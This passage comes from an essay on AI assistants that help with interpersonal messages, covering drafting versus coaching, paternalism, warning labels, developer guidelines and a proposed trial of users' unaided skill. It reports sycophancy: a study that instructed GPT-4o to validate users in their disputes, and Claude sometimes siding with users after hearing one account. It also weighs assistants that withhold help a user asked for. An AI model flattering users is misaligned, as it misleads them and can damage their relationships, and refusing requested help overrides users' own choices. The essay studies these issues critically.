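A draft can also help someone who would otherwise say nothing. Eight of the 15 people in the PeerPen study mostly read other people's posts without answering, and they said this was because they were uncomfortable writing supportive replies. Several of them became more willing to respond when they had the tool.

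One of these participants nevertheless worried that easy replies would detach people from the other person's feelings. She would use the tool to answer an anonymous poster but not someone she knew. Another found that the tool saved her no effort, because its drafts matched neither her voice nor what she would have said.

### The charge of paternalism

An adult who asks a chatbot to write an apology and gets a question in return may feel treated like a pupil. They may already apologise well and just be tired after a night shift, and they can get a draft from another chatbot in ten seconds.

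The objection is strong because nobody has shown that drafts weaken social skill. A designer who withheld them would certainly annoy users, and might not prevent any harm. Denton and colleagues want developers to take long-term effects seriously, but accept that doing so raises a problem of paternalism, since people and cultures differ about what a good life involves. They don't want to replace users' immediate preferences with one fixed idea of their welfare.

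The assistant could resolve most of the disagreement by offering a choice instead of refusing. It could ask once, "Shall I write this, or help you write it?", and remember the answer for that kind of message. If Tom wants the draft, he gets it straight away. Some people in the gratitude study asked for this kind of control, including one who wanted the help hidden until they clicked a button. An app Tom installed specifically to get better at difficult conversations can reasonably withhold drafts, because he has asked it to.

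Ruth has interests too, and she isn't there to choose, which is a reason for the assistant not to invent feelings or facts on Tom's behalf. It doesn't justify refusing to help him, just as it wouldn't justify forbidding him to ask his sister for help. The assistant could leave gaps in a draft for things only Tom knows, such as why he was late and what he can honestly promise. Tom would still save most of the time, and at least some of the sentences Ruth read would be his own.

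### Warnings about flattery

Sycophantic AI would undermine every form of help described here. Legislators have considered requiring warning labels, which would be much easier than changing how chatbots behave.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warning labels on 2,610 people. Each participant talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real dispute from their own life. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the chat. The first banner stated only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

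Labeling the chatbot as AI made no detectable difference. The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in it and how objective it seemed by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood and cared for, and no label significantly changed how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. The researchers had decided in advance that effects smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and that they would count a label as ineffective only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a larger benefit. With the strongest label, people's belief in being right fell by 0.09, and the interval ran from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.02, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The fall is also close to the statistically significant drop of 0.11 in perceived objectivity.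 For willingness to repair the relationship, the interval ran from −0.12 to 0.09, which rules out a benefit larger than 0.15.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People may read that a chatbot can agree with users who are wrong and assume that this happens only to others. Flattery may also work by making people feel understood, which the labels didn't change. They propose changing the replies instead, so that the AI offers several perspectives or asks questions that help users think the situation through, but they didn't test either idea.

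Questions may be better than neutral replies, which people often take as approval, as Cheng and colleagues noted. If the AI asks Tom, "How would Ruth describe last night?", he has to put her side into words. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people in a dispute to a flattering, neutral or questioning AI, having them write to the other person, and counting the apologies.

### What developers promise and what they measure

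Developers have published guidelines that address some of these problems. Anthropic says that Claude should not give confident verdicts based on one person's account, for example by agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. It acknowledges that Claude has sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, a news item, lists encouraging offline relationships among OpenAI's principles for teenagers.

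Anthropic and OpenAI also have broader documents on how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude, and the company uses it in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI acknowledges that the models in use did not yet fully reflect it.

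A chatbot could follow such guidelines perfectly and still leave its users less capable. Anthropic's post about users' well-being describes evaluations of how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and of how often it tells people what they want to hear. Both evaluations measure what Claude writes rather than its effect on users' abilities. A user could receive honest, considerate replies for a year and still end up unable to face a difficult message without them.

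Denton and colleagues trace this gap partly to how developers train models. Developers commonly have people judge individual replies as they read them, then train the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Someone comparing a finished apology with a question will probably prefer the apology, since that is what they asked for. In the gratitude study, people rated suggested wording as easier and more pleasant to use than questions, and their mood improved more with it, so a company that relied on user ratings would choose the suggestions. Those who accepted more suggestions enjoyed the tool more but felt less ownership of the text.

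Measuring over a longer period doesn't help if a company measures the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues point to recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. Designers of these systems first aimed for clicks and later for long-term value, which they usually measured by whether users kept coming back. By that measure, Tom would count as a success if he came back for help with every apology he owed.

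The paper recommends balancing several goals over time. An invented example shows what that would involve. Suppose a developer scores each form of help as follows:

score = satisfaction now + *w* × later change in unaided skill

In a hypothetical example, full drafts get 4.5 for satisfaction and change later skill by −0.1, while feedback gets 4.1 and changes later skill by +0.3. The overall score is satisfaction plus *w* times the change in skill. Drafts score higher when *w* is below 1, both score 4.4 when it is 1, and feedback scores higher when it is above 1. Choosing *w* means judging how much future ability is worth, and the simplest way to avoid paternalism is to let users choose. Nobody can currently do this calculation for real assistants, because no developer appears to have published the figures for later skill.

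### Measuring what users can do unaided

A useful standard for an assistant that helps with relationships would be how its users treat other people without AI after weeks of using it. A developer could test this by randomly assigning consenting adults to a version that drafts messages, one that asks questions, or one that gives feedback. A fourth group would not use AI for personal messages. After eight weeks, everyone would go without AI for two weeks.

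A friend or relative who had agreed at the start to take part would then rate how the participant handled a recurring disagreement between them, without knowing which version the participant had used. Researchers would also include participants who never raised the disagreement, because leaving them out would make an assistant look better than it was if it had made timid people less willing to speak up.

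There could be two pass marks. To show that it does no serious harm, an assistant's 95% confidence interval would have to rule out a loss of more than 0.2 standard deviations compared with the group without AI. To show that it leaves people more capable, the whole interval would have to be above zero. With 400 people in each group, the interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.14

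An assistant with no real effect would then pass the first test about 80% of the time. An assistant that improved people's conduct by 0.2 standard deviations would pass the second test about as often. With four groups, a total of 1,600 people would need to finish the study. That scale is realistic, since the three-week trial of sycophantic AI was nearly as large, but recruiting that many friends and relatives would be harder.

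Denton and colleagues warn that long studies are hard to scale, and that changes in people's lives are hard to attribute to a model when so much else is happening to them. Random assignment addresses the attribution problem, but a company still could not repeat an eight-week trial for every update. Between trials, the assistant could occasionally ask users for a first attempt before helping, and the developer could track whether those attempts improved over the months. People might write carelessly if they knew help was coming, so the developer would need to check this measure against the full trial.

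Asking users about their habits would be easier still, but it wouldn't measure their skill. *PAUSE* (Alam, 2026) presents a short self-check that asks people how they have used AI over the past two weeks, including in communicating with others, and scores each area from 0 to 100. Alam describes it as an aid to reflection and offers no evidence that it is a valid measurement. A high score means that someone reports handing a lot over to AI, not that they have lost any ability. A person who has AI write every work email could still be very good at making up with a friend.

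The test would also need a fair definition of "unaided". People who normally use dictation, spelling correction or an interpreter should keep them, because without them the test would measure the disability or language barrier rather than the assistant's effect. People should also be allowed to argue in the language they usually use with each other, such as Polish.
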